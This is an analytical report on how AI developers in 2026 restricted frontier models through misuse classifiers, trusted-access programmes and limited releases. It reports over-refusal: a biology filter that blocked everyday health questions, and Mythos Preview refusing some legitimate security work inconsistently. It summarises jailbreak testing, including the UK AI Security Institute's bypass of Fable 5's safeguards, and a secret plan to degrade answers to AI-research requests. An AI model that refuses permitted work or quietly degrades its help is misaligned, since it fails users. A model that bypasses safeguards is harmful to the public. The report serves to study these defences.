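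The evidence on biology was harder to interpret. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The result suggested that the model could substitute for scarce expertise, though six teams is a tiny sample. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for help with new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, though much less clearly than earlier models had. Anthropic still replaced its old filter, which had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, with one that covered most of biology and chemistry.

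Fable 5 also had classifiers against distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on large numbers of its answers. Anthropic argued that a rival could release such a copy without appropriate safeguards.

Each cybersecurity request can go through two checks. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It sends anything suspicious to a separate language model trained to recognise misuse, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the request. This presumably saves computing power, since the larger checker processes only a fraction of the traffic. Anthropic trained the checker on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that its own automated attackers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works by itself, because those allow the most widespread abuse.

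When the system blocks a request in one of Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice naming that model. Software that uses the API gets a refusal by default, with a category indicating the reason, but its developer can choose to have another model answer.

Falling back to a weaker model annoys people less than refusing their requests, but it is only as safe as the weaker model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, which is reassuring if Opus 4.8 is not very dangerous. The fallback model also changes over time. When Anthropic launched Opus 5, it began sending Fable 5's blocked biology requests to that model. People whose questions set off the classifier then got help from a stronger model than before, although the classifier had not changed.

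Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, meaning that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The main purpose is to miss fewer harmful requests. The margin also makes minor jailbreaks less serious, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier only reaches material that was probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, but the fallback still came on in under 5% of sessions.

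The classifiers worked well when nobody was trying to get past them. On ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 turns out of a maximum of 300. They apparently could not recognise an attack until some of the work had been done. 10a Labs, one of the outside testers, similarly noticed that the classifiers reacted not only to risky words but also to the broader pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared.

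### Testing the safeguards before launch

Anthropic expected the classifiers to hold for several days under continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. It wanted any jailbreak to take so much time and effort that the company could detect and stop it before anyone used it widely.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that a bug bounty, a contest that pays outsiders for successful attacks, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Details in the system card make this less impressive. Those hours were spent on a public contest against Opus 4.8, with similar but not identical safeguards. Two of about 100,000 attempts succeeded, each on one of the simpler tasks. A private contest against Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions and none succeeded, but it was brief, and Anthropic's checks on participants limited how many people took part. Contestants also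 had no API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks.

Anthropic's automated attacker had up to 400 turns to make a model complete a short cybersecurity task. With each model's normal safeguards in place, it succeeded on 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7. Some of the tasks were simple and also had legitimate uses, so the 5% success rate against Fable 5 is not very alarming.

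The most worrying result came from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the final version of the safeguards on Fable 5. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get it to complete a long task, but they were working on changes that might achieve this. Testing was still under way when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned against judging the safeguards' strength by the time and effort it spent, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

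In tests by another outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, Fable 5 complied with no harmful single requests, even with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. This is compatible with the institute's result, because a filter can stop every published jailbreak and still fail against a skilled team that invents a new one. The partner's result is reassuring about casual misuse, but the institute's is better evidence about determined attackers, who are the most likely to cause serious harm.

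The tests suggest that a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 was hard to find, but they can't show that the safeguards would last for several days against top experts. The institute had spent only two or three days testing them. The company Trajectory Labs looked for a universal jailbreak for about five days and did not find one, but it was attacking Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards. Anthropic could have waited for the institute to finish. Because it launched first, anything the institute found later could affect only updates to the safeguards, not the decision to release. Three days after the launch, the US government intervened over a much narrower bypass, and Anthropic suspended the model until 1 July.

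### Why most flagged sessions are honest

A made-up example shows why a wide safety margin mainly affects honest users. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 sessions with a model are malicious. The classifier flags 50,000 sessions, or 5%, including 99 of the malicious ones. The other 49,901 flagged sessions are honest, so about 0.2% of the flagged sessions are malicious.

This classifier would be quite accurate. It catches 99% of malicious sessions and lets through 95% of honest ones. But honest sessions outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one, so a small error rate among them produces far more flags than all the attackers do. More generally, let *p* be the share of sessions that are malicious, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of honest sessions that it flags by mistake. The malicious share of flagged sessions is

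*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In the example *p* is 0.0001, *s* is 0.99 and *f* is about 0.05. For even half of the flagged sessions to be malicious, *f* would have to fall to about 0.0001, or one mistake in 10,000 honest sessions.

Suppose the developer could choose a narrower margin that flags 5,000 sessions and catches 95 of the malicious ones. These numbers are also invented.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
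|---|---|---|
| Sessions flagged | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Malicious sessions caught | 95 | 99 |
| Malicious sessions missed | 5 | 1 |
| Honest sessions flagged | 4,905 | 49,901 |
| Malicious share of flagged sessions | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The wide margin catches four more malicious sessions and flags 44,996 more honest ones, or about 11,000 for each extra catch. That could still be worth it, because an honest user whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 usually gets a decent answer, while a single missed session might help someone shut down a hospital's computers. The trade-off looks much worse if the developer does anything harsher than switching models. If each session came from a different customer, banning everyone flagged under the wide margin would remove about 500 honest customers for each attacker.

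The example overstates the classifier's effectiveness because it treats every session separately, whereas a real attacker can try again after being blocked. This helps explain why Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, and uses it to look for attacks spread over many requests.

### What the blocks cost users

The average of under 5% also doesn't show how much the rate of fallbacks varied between users. Someone who used Fable 5 for accounting might never have seen a fallback, while a biology student would have seen one almost every time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The filter blocked everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology along with the dangerous ones. Andrej Karpathy,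 a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios at the launch that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model. The company later said it would otherwise have held Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it built a more precise biology filter. The broad filter was clearly better for most customers, who got the model earlier and lost little. Biologists got a model that was little use for their work, though they would have had no Fable 5 at all during a delay. In August Anthropic narrowed the filter, which cut biology fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%, but the filter still blocked professional research in areas such as virology and drug design.

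Anthropic's usual test for excessive caution, which uses sensitive but harmless requests, detected almost none of this. Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of those requests through the API. This may be because a request that Opus 4.8 answers does not count as a refusal, or because few of the test questions were about the blocked subjects. Either way, a developer that wants to know how much its blocks affect users has to count fallbacks among real users.

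Honest programmers paid too. The classifier that Anthropic added after the June suspension flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### The hidden restriction on AI research

Fable 5 launched with one more restriction, which users could not see. It applied to work on building the most advanced language models, such as the systems used to train them and the design of AI chips. According to the system card's original wording, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still answer these requests rather than fall back to another model, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful, for example by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

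Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. This doesn't explain why the restriction had to be secret. Secrecy does make a classifier harder to avoid, because users who are notified can learn which requests trigger it. But Anthropic had accepted that drawback when it chose to notify users about restrictions in cybersecurity and biology, where the possible harm was more immediate.

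A hidden restriction is also much worse for honest users when the classifier makes a mistake. A researcher who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the question or use a different tool, but one who sees no notice might follow bad advice or abandon a good idea because the model's help was poor. Anyone comparing Fable 5 with other models on this kind of work would also have unknowingly measured the restriction.

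Critics found the paragraph in the 319-page system card within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the protest came both from open-model researchers who often criticise Anthropic and from AI safety experts who usually side with it. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret loss of access appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. By the next day Anthropic had apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the restriction visible. On 11 June it changed the system card, and such requests now fall back to an Opus model, as other restricted requests do.

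The change dealt with the secrecy but not with an objection from Jeremy Howard of Fast AI, a nonprofit research group. Howard pointed out that Anthropic still let its own staff use its best model for advanced AI research while hindering everyone else, which would increase its lead. Anthropic could answer that it trusts its own safeguards more than its competitors', but a company with purely commercial motives would impose the same restriction. The test results also provide little support for it. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at AI research, and it admitted it was uncertain how severe the risk was. Tests gave much stronger support for the cybersecurity and biology blocks, which made the model somewhat less useful to Anthropic's own customers without holding back its rivals.

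## Limiting who can use a model

Classifiers rely mainly on the content of a request, but defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. A developer that also knows who is asking can help the defender and refuse the attacker. Trusted access programmes give developers that knowledge. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each ran one for cybersecurity, and Anthropic and OpenAI also ran them for biology.

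### From application to revocation

Anthropic's programme for security work has had three tiers since October, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Red Team Access adds writing exploits and penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its systems to find weak points. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and flight software, and Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government.

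The first step is an identity check. Individuals must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds these, though Anthropic can consult the records, for example when someone appeals. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. Individuals, including independent researchers and people who maintain open-source software, can get only Defense Access.

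Applicants then have to show what they want the model for. A description of the work is enough for Defense Access. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence it can check, such as a testing firm's accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A company with its own red team has to name the team's leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and document its security programme. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile usually won't be enough, which seems wise, since an attacker could easily invent a convincing career in security.

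The programme also has rules on account security, because vetting achieves little if someone steals a vetted user's login. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and new API keys (the passwords that software uses) at least every seven days. From 15 December it will require phishing-resistant login and ban long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network connections. Anthropic relies on the organisation's word for much of this, but its own system enforces the rule on keys.

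Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. On most business products, approval takes effect only once an administrator assigns the access to particular staff. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users, and Specialized Access allows up to 25. If an organisation exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its users lose the access until the organisation is back under the limit.

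Members must also let Anthropic retain their data, except for some organisations that were already exempt. Anthropic is preparing a system that would automatically monitor records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) likewise warned that the company's more permissive models might not be available to customers who want no data kept. OpenAI was most concerned about access through other companies' platforms, where it knows less about who the users are and what they are doing.

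Approved users still face limits. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email sent in September before the three tiers existed, limited the new permissions to the uses the customer had described. The company reserved the right to narrow or revoke them if the customer went beyond those uses.

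Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. In August, OpenAI's verification process allowed no retries or appeals, and its support staff could not explain results. OpenAI also removed some individual users' access because of an error in its checks. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

### OpenAI's changing levels

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels it had by May. Ordinary customers used GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders used the same model, but classifiers blocked fewer of their requests. A smaller group that protected critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

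OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. OpenAI first asked for a working exploit, which a defender might need to check that a fix works. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and suggested harmless alternatives, such as a tool that checks which version of React a site runs. With verified access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When OpenAI then asked for an attack on a live website, GPT-5.5 refused even with verified access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and showed it working against a test server.

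OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the top access level mainly gave users more permissions rather than a more skilled model. The next version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, also had extra training in finding flaws and writing exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced this version on 10 August along with two new tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removed the filters around the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Red gave access to the specialised models.

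OpenAI measured how often each option completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal filters and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Removing the filters made almost no difference because Sol itself still refused. The test left out the everyday defensive work that Blue is for. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Blue fixed a gap that had kept Hugging Face's staff from using frontier models while they responded to their own security incident.

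What each tier offers now depends on the model. At the end of November, OpenAI listed these settings, among others:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
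| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Blue approval therefore changes nothing for someone using GPT-6.2 Astra. A hospital security team with Blue approval must choose between the newest model with all its usual blocks and an older one with fewer. This is a cautious way to introduce a stronger model, but a defender who passes every check for a tier can still get less from it with each new generation of models.

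OpenAI has restricted access to the top tier in other ways. In August it said approved individuals and organisations could use both tiers, but individuals can now apply only for Blue. GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered, so a stolen key alone is not enough to use it.

### Glasswing and the later programmes

Anthropic first gave access by invitation to about 50 Project Glasswing participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the June expansion added power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency received access. For later rounds, Anthropic prioritized essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source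 software and safety testers.

A short member list let Anthropic choose organisations with a lot to protect and deal with each one directly. But outsiders with a good case for access had no standard way to make it. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

The Cyber Verification Program replaced some of that lobbying with an application form. Until October, it offered a single level of access and covered only Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos models. The program adjusts only the cybersecurity safeguards, so even a member with Specialized Access gets the normal biology blocks.

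Biologists must go through the separate Life Sciences Verification Program. In August Anthropic said it was working with the US government to set up an access scheme for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the programme as invite-only in September, but by the launch of Mythos 5.2 in November Anthropic was inviting researchers to apply.

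OpenAI has two schemes for biology. Vetted organisations that want to use its ordinary models apply through the form *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Their research must fit the institution's mission, and they must promise controls against misuse by their own staff, including a named person who oversees access. They must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected unauthorised access or misuse. OpenAI can suspend them at its sole discretion without a refund.

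The other scheme is for GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised in drug discovery and related research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires applicants to do research with a clear public benefit, to have good safety oversight, and to restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. These conditions rely more on the applicant's institution than the cybersecurity checks do. This makes sense because a university laboratory usually has people responsible for biosafety, while a freelance security researcher may have no comparable oversight.

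Google's equivalent for cybersecurity is the Fairwind Program. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners only. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the launch of Fairwind on 2 September with a newer model and more than 650 partners. Google reviews each applicant's security history and ethical record, and members may give access only to their internal security teams. Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, members also may not share or resell access and must track what employees do. Google tells applicants to contact their cloud account team but does not publish a detailed checklist like Anthropic's.

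### Receiving the result without using the model

In output-only access, the developer or a partner runs the model on a fixed task and gives the customer only the result, such as a patch or a security alert. This suits organisations that need a model's dangerous ability but don't need to control it. A hospital, for example, can learn which flaws to fix in its software without prompting Mythos itself.

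*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced on 21 August that Anthropic's Claude Security product could run on Mythos 5. An administrator switches the product on, and a user chooses code to scan. The model returns a list of flaws, with a severity rating and a suggested fix for each. If the user then wants help with a fix, they get whichever model their organisation can already use, not Mythos. A person has to approve every patch. The product was open to any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, which gave many organisations without direct access to Mythos a way to use it for scanning code.

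Output-only access removes the easiest route to misuse, since a customer can't directly ask the model for an exploit. A list of flaws could still help an attacker who scanned someone else's software. Anthropic says the tool scans code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code into their own repository. The attacker would still have to turn the flaws into exploits without Mythos, whose ability to do this is much of what made it dangerous. Someone could also hide instructions to the model in the code being scanned. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended task.

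Other companies can sell similar services. Under the Cyber Verification Program, a security firm may use Claude on a client's behalf if its own staff review the results and the client never prompts the model or sees its raw answers. It may also build a defensive product with the same restrictions on the customer. Each service or product needs separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak members from using their access to serve customers, but it has a separate partner programme for companies that want to put its cyber models into their products and services.

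### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

People outside the approved group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April, and most of what other outlets reported came from its account. The users belonged to a private Discord group that gathered information about unreleased AI models. According to Tech Brew (2026), they told Bloomberg that they had gained access on 7 April. Tech Brew also noted that they had the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

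The group apparently did not have to break any sophisticated defences. Fortune (2026) relayed that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was using information about Anthropic's earlier practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group had used Mythos Preview continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

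The evidence that the group had access to the model is fairly strong. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, according to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that contractor, according to The Next Web. None of these reports suggests that the group copied the model's weights or caused any damage. The date the group gained access comes only from the group itself.

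If the account is right, people Anthropic had never vetted used its most restricted model for two weeks, and neither the membership limit nor the monitoring stopped them. Curious hobbyists may be hard to detect, because a classifier built to flag cyberattacks will flag little if nobody attempts one. But a spy agency that got in the same way would also have reason to make its early requests look ordinary.

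### How the risk grows with membership

Suppose each organisation with access has a 0.5% chance of letting an outsider use the model over some period. This number is invented, since nobody has published a reliable leak rate. If the organisations leak independently of each other, the chance that at least one of *n* organisations does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the chance for each. For 50 organisations, roughly the number in Glasswing at first, this comes to about 22%. For 200, its approximate size after the June expansion, it is 63%. It reaches 96% for 650, the size of Google's programme, if the same rate applied there.

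A developer that goes from 50 members to 200 has to cut each member's chance of a leak to about 0.125% to keep the overall chance of a leak at 22%. This is a good reason to tighten the rules on logins and keys as a programme grows, and to prefer output-only access, where a stolen account gives the thief much less.

Leaks are unlikely to be independent, because many organisations use the same contractors and a single weakness could expose several of them at once. Counting members also misses the reported Mythos Preview leak, because it came through one of Anthropic's own contractors.

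The sum leaves out how bad a leak would be. Because the developer can cut off a stolen login, the speed of detection matters about as much as the chance of a leak. Four leaks that each last an hour could easily do less harm than one that lasts two weeks.

### Who gets chosen

Trusted access programmes let AI companies influence which cybersecurity defenders are strong. Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" of cybersecurity because access to their models is now a competitive advantage alongside talent and data. A security firm with access to the best model can find flaws that its rivals miss. The developer also profits from a model it says is too dangerous to sell without restrictions.

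OpenAI replies that it does not want this role. Its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. The company said it would use clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automate them over time. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic was then giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. This comparison somewhat overstates how much wider OpenAI's access was, because most of those users would get existing models with fewer blocks. OpenAI also limited its more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to a small group at first.

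OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and other large companies among the early participants. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for security teams, including ones that work on open-source software. Anthropic later set up a $35 million fund for open-source security. The credits and the fund help with the cost of using a model, but a small team still has to qualify for access.

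Published criteria are fairer than lobbying because applicants can see what to provide and, if rejected, can at least work out why. But they still favour established organisations. A company can satisfy part of Anthropic's Red Team requirements with a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. A small testing firm without the usual credentials can qualify through certified staff and client references, but only if it has been in business for a year. It would be hard to design a check that is easy for a talented newcomer but not for a patient criminal. OpenAI's refusal in August to hear appeals or explain its results is harder to defend, because applicants can't tell whether OpenAI applied its criteria correctly.

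Developers also have a good reason to give some organisations access first. When a maker of widely used software fixes a flaw, millions of its users become safer, so Google gives early access to core technology platforms as well as governments and critical infrastructure. But a small water company with unusual control software gains little from a fix to somebody else's browser, and it may be less able to cope with an attack.

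Organisations in some countries also wait longer for access than others. GPT-Rosalind was available only to qualified customers in the US from April until September, when OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. The application route for academic laboratories is still open only to US universities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Anthropic has said future Glasswing expansions will include organisations overseas, but after the June suspension it restored Mythos 5 first to a set of US organisations, with the US government's approval.

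Better identity checks could make such exclusions easier. When the US government barred foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had no immediate way to verify who its users were, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to Techzine. With a good verification system, it might have kept serving Americans, which would have spared many customers but also made a ban on foreigners much easier to apply.

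Organisations without access depend heavily on what members are allowed to tell them. Anthropic initially required Glasswing participants to keep their discoveries confidential. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that the company then changed the agreements. Members may now share findings with other firms, governments, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public if they follow responsible disclosure practices, which usually means giving the software's maker time to fix a flaw first.

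Anthropic said it included the confidentiality terms at the request of participants. That is believable, since a company would not want its competitors to publicise its security flaws, but the original terms protected members and disadvantaged everyone else who ran the same software. The new terms allow members to share their findings but do not require them to. A company outside the programme still depends on a member examining the software it uses and choosing to share the findings.

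## What a developer learns from a limited release

A limited release lets a developer see how a model behaves in real work before everyone can use it. Tests before launch reveal less about this because somebody has to think of each task in advance. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that misuse of its API often differed from what the company had feared most. In 2026, the members of Project Glasswing taught Anthropic a lot about Mythos Preview's strengths and faults, but they could teach it little about misuse because they were defenders.

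### What Glasswing members found

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, used Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) singles out the model's ability to combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit. Other leading models found many of the same bugs but stopped before turning them into a working attack. This matters to a company with a long list of unfixed minor bugs, because some of them may be dangerous in combination.

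Cloudflare also found that Mythos Preview erratically refused some legitimate requests, even though Anthropic had provided a version without the extra safeguards on public models. The model declined to look for flaws in one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case it confirmed several serious memory bugs but would not write a demonstration exploit until Cloudflare framed the request differently. A test that phrases each request in only one way could easily miss this inconsistency. Cloudflare concluded that the model's own refusals were too inconsistent to protect the public and that any general release would need further safeguards. A few of the patches the model wrote for Cloudflare also fixed the original bug but broke other code.

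According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped one member bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, a use that had little to do with software flaws.

False alarms matter a great deal because a person has to investigate each one. Cloudflare saw more of them in code written in C and C++, which let a program handle memory directly. It had set up its system to report too much rather than too little, and then used a second AI agent to try to disprove each finding. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare's team considers the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. This presumably describes the findings that survived the checks, but neither company gave a figure.

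Anthropic published figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) deserved one of those ratings. The model raised few false alarms but overrated nearly a third of the real flaws. A benchmark of known flaws could not have measured this as well, because the hard part is judging flaws that nobody has judged before.

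The results for curl were much less striking. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, recounts signing a contract for access that never arrived and accepting a scan that someone else ran. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with barely any false positives. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing".

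Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos Preview had less left to find. Curl is therefore a poor guide to what the model would find in ordinary software, but a fairly good test of whether it could find flaws that earlier tools had missed. On that test, it did only slightly better than those tools.

The Firefox results are harder to interpret. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox 150, of which Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low in severity. Anthropic points out that the total was over ten times the number Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and much better techniques for using them. After fixing a first batch of bugs that Anthropic sent in February, Mozilla had built its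 own harness, the software that points a model at code, lets it run tests and filters the results. The harness accounts for some of the tenfold increase, but Mozilla doesn't say how much.

Epoch AI sees the same problem across the whole programme. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending on finding vulnerabilities, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. A limited release has no control group unless a member runs an older model with the same harness and budget. Cloudflare made a similar comparison but published no counts.

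Mozilla also learned what the model could not do. The logs showed many attempts to escape Firefox's sandbox by a route that human researchers had used successfully, but a design change Mozilla had since made to the browser blocked them. This is useful evidence because Firefox is a real, well-defended target, unlike the simulated networks in most cybersecurity tests.

### Why good behaviour proves little

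Anthropic chose Glasswing members partly because they were unlikely to attack anyone. If none of them misused the model, that is almost no evidence of what the public would do with it. The programme also left the most important safeguards for a public launch untested. Anthropic did not block members' cybersecurity requests, so they had no reason to look for a way past a block. To test those safeguards for Fable 5, Anthropic had to rely on contests and outside testers, and someone reported a bypass within days of the launch.

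A developer can also misjudge how common false alarms will be if it relies on vetted users. Security staff routinely ask for exploits, so a cybersecurity classifier will flag them far more often than it flags most people. They rarely ask about biology, so Anthropic could not have learned from two months of Glasswing how many everyday health questions Fable 5's biology filter would block.

Even a group that resembles the public perfectly may be too small to reveal a rare harm. Suppose that 5,000 people use a model and none of them causes a serious incident. If each person independently has the same chance *p* of causing one, the chance of seeing no incidents among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

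(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 5,000 users the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. If the developer then opened the model to 10 million people, a rate of 0.06% would mean 6,000 incidents. The true number could also be zero, and the trial can't distinguish between the two. To lower the bound to ten incidents among 10 million people, the developer would need about 3 million users without an incident, which is too many for a limited release.

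The bound holds only if the two groups are alike, and vetting is meant to make them different. It also assumes that the developer notices every incident. If the developer notices only one in ten, the bound rises tenfold to 0.6%, or up to 60,000 cases among 10 million users. Perfect detection is unlikely, since the Discord group that got into Mythos Preview had reportedly been using it for two weeks when Bloomberg exposed the group's access.

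### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI first tried to learn from a gradual release in 2019, with GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive writing on a large scale, so in February it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, says that the gaps between releases allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

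Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI was limiting the model's ability rather than who could use it. Only selected partners could study the full model before November. OpenAI named four of them in August. Cornell University studied whether people believed what GPT-2 wrote, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias in the model. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone had retrained the model.

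Several of the findings were worrying. In one of Cornell's experiments, 72% of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had helped select the GPT-2 articles. The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate for practical use.

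OpenAI released the full model anyway. One reason was that Cornell's readers gave its writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. But the 355-million-parameter version had scored 6.07. If OpenAI had gone straight from that version to the full model, the increase would have been 0.84 rather than 0.19. Releasing the model in stages made the last step look safer, though the full model's writing was just as credible either way.

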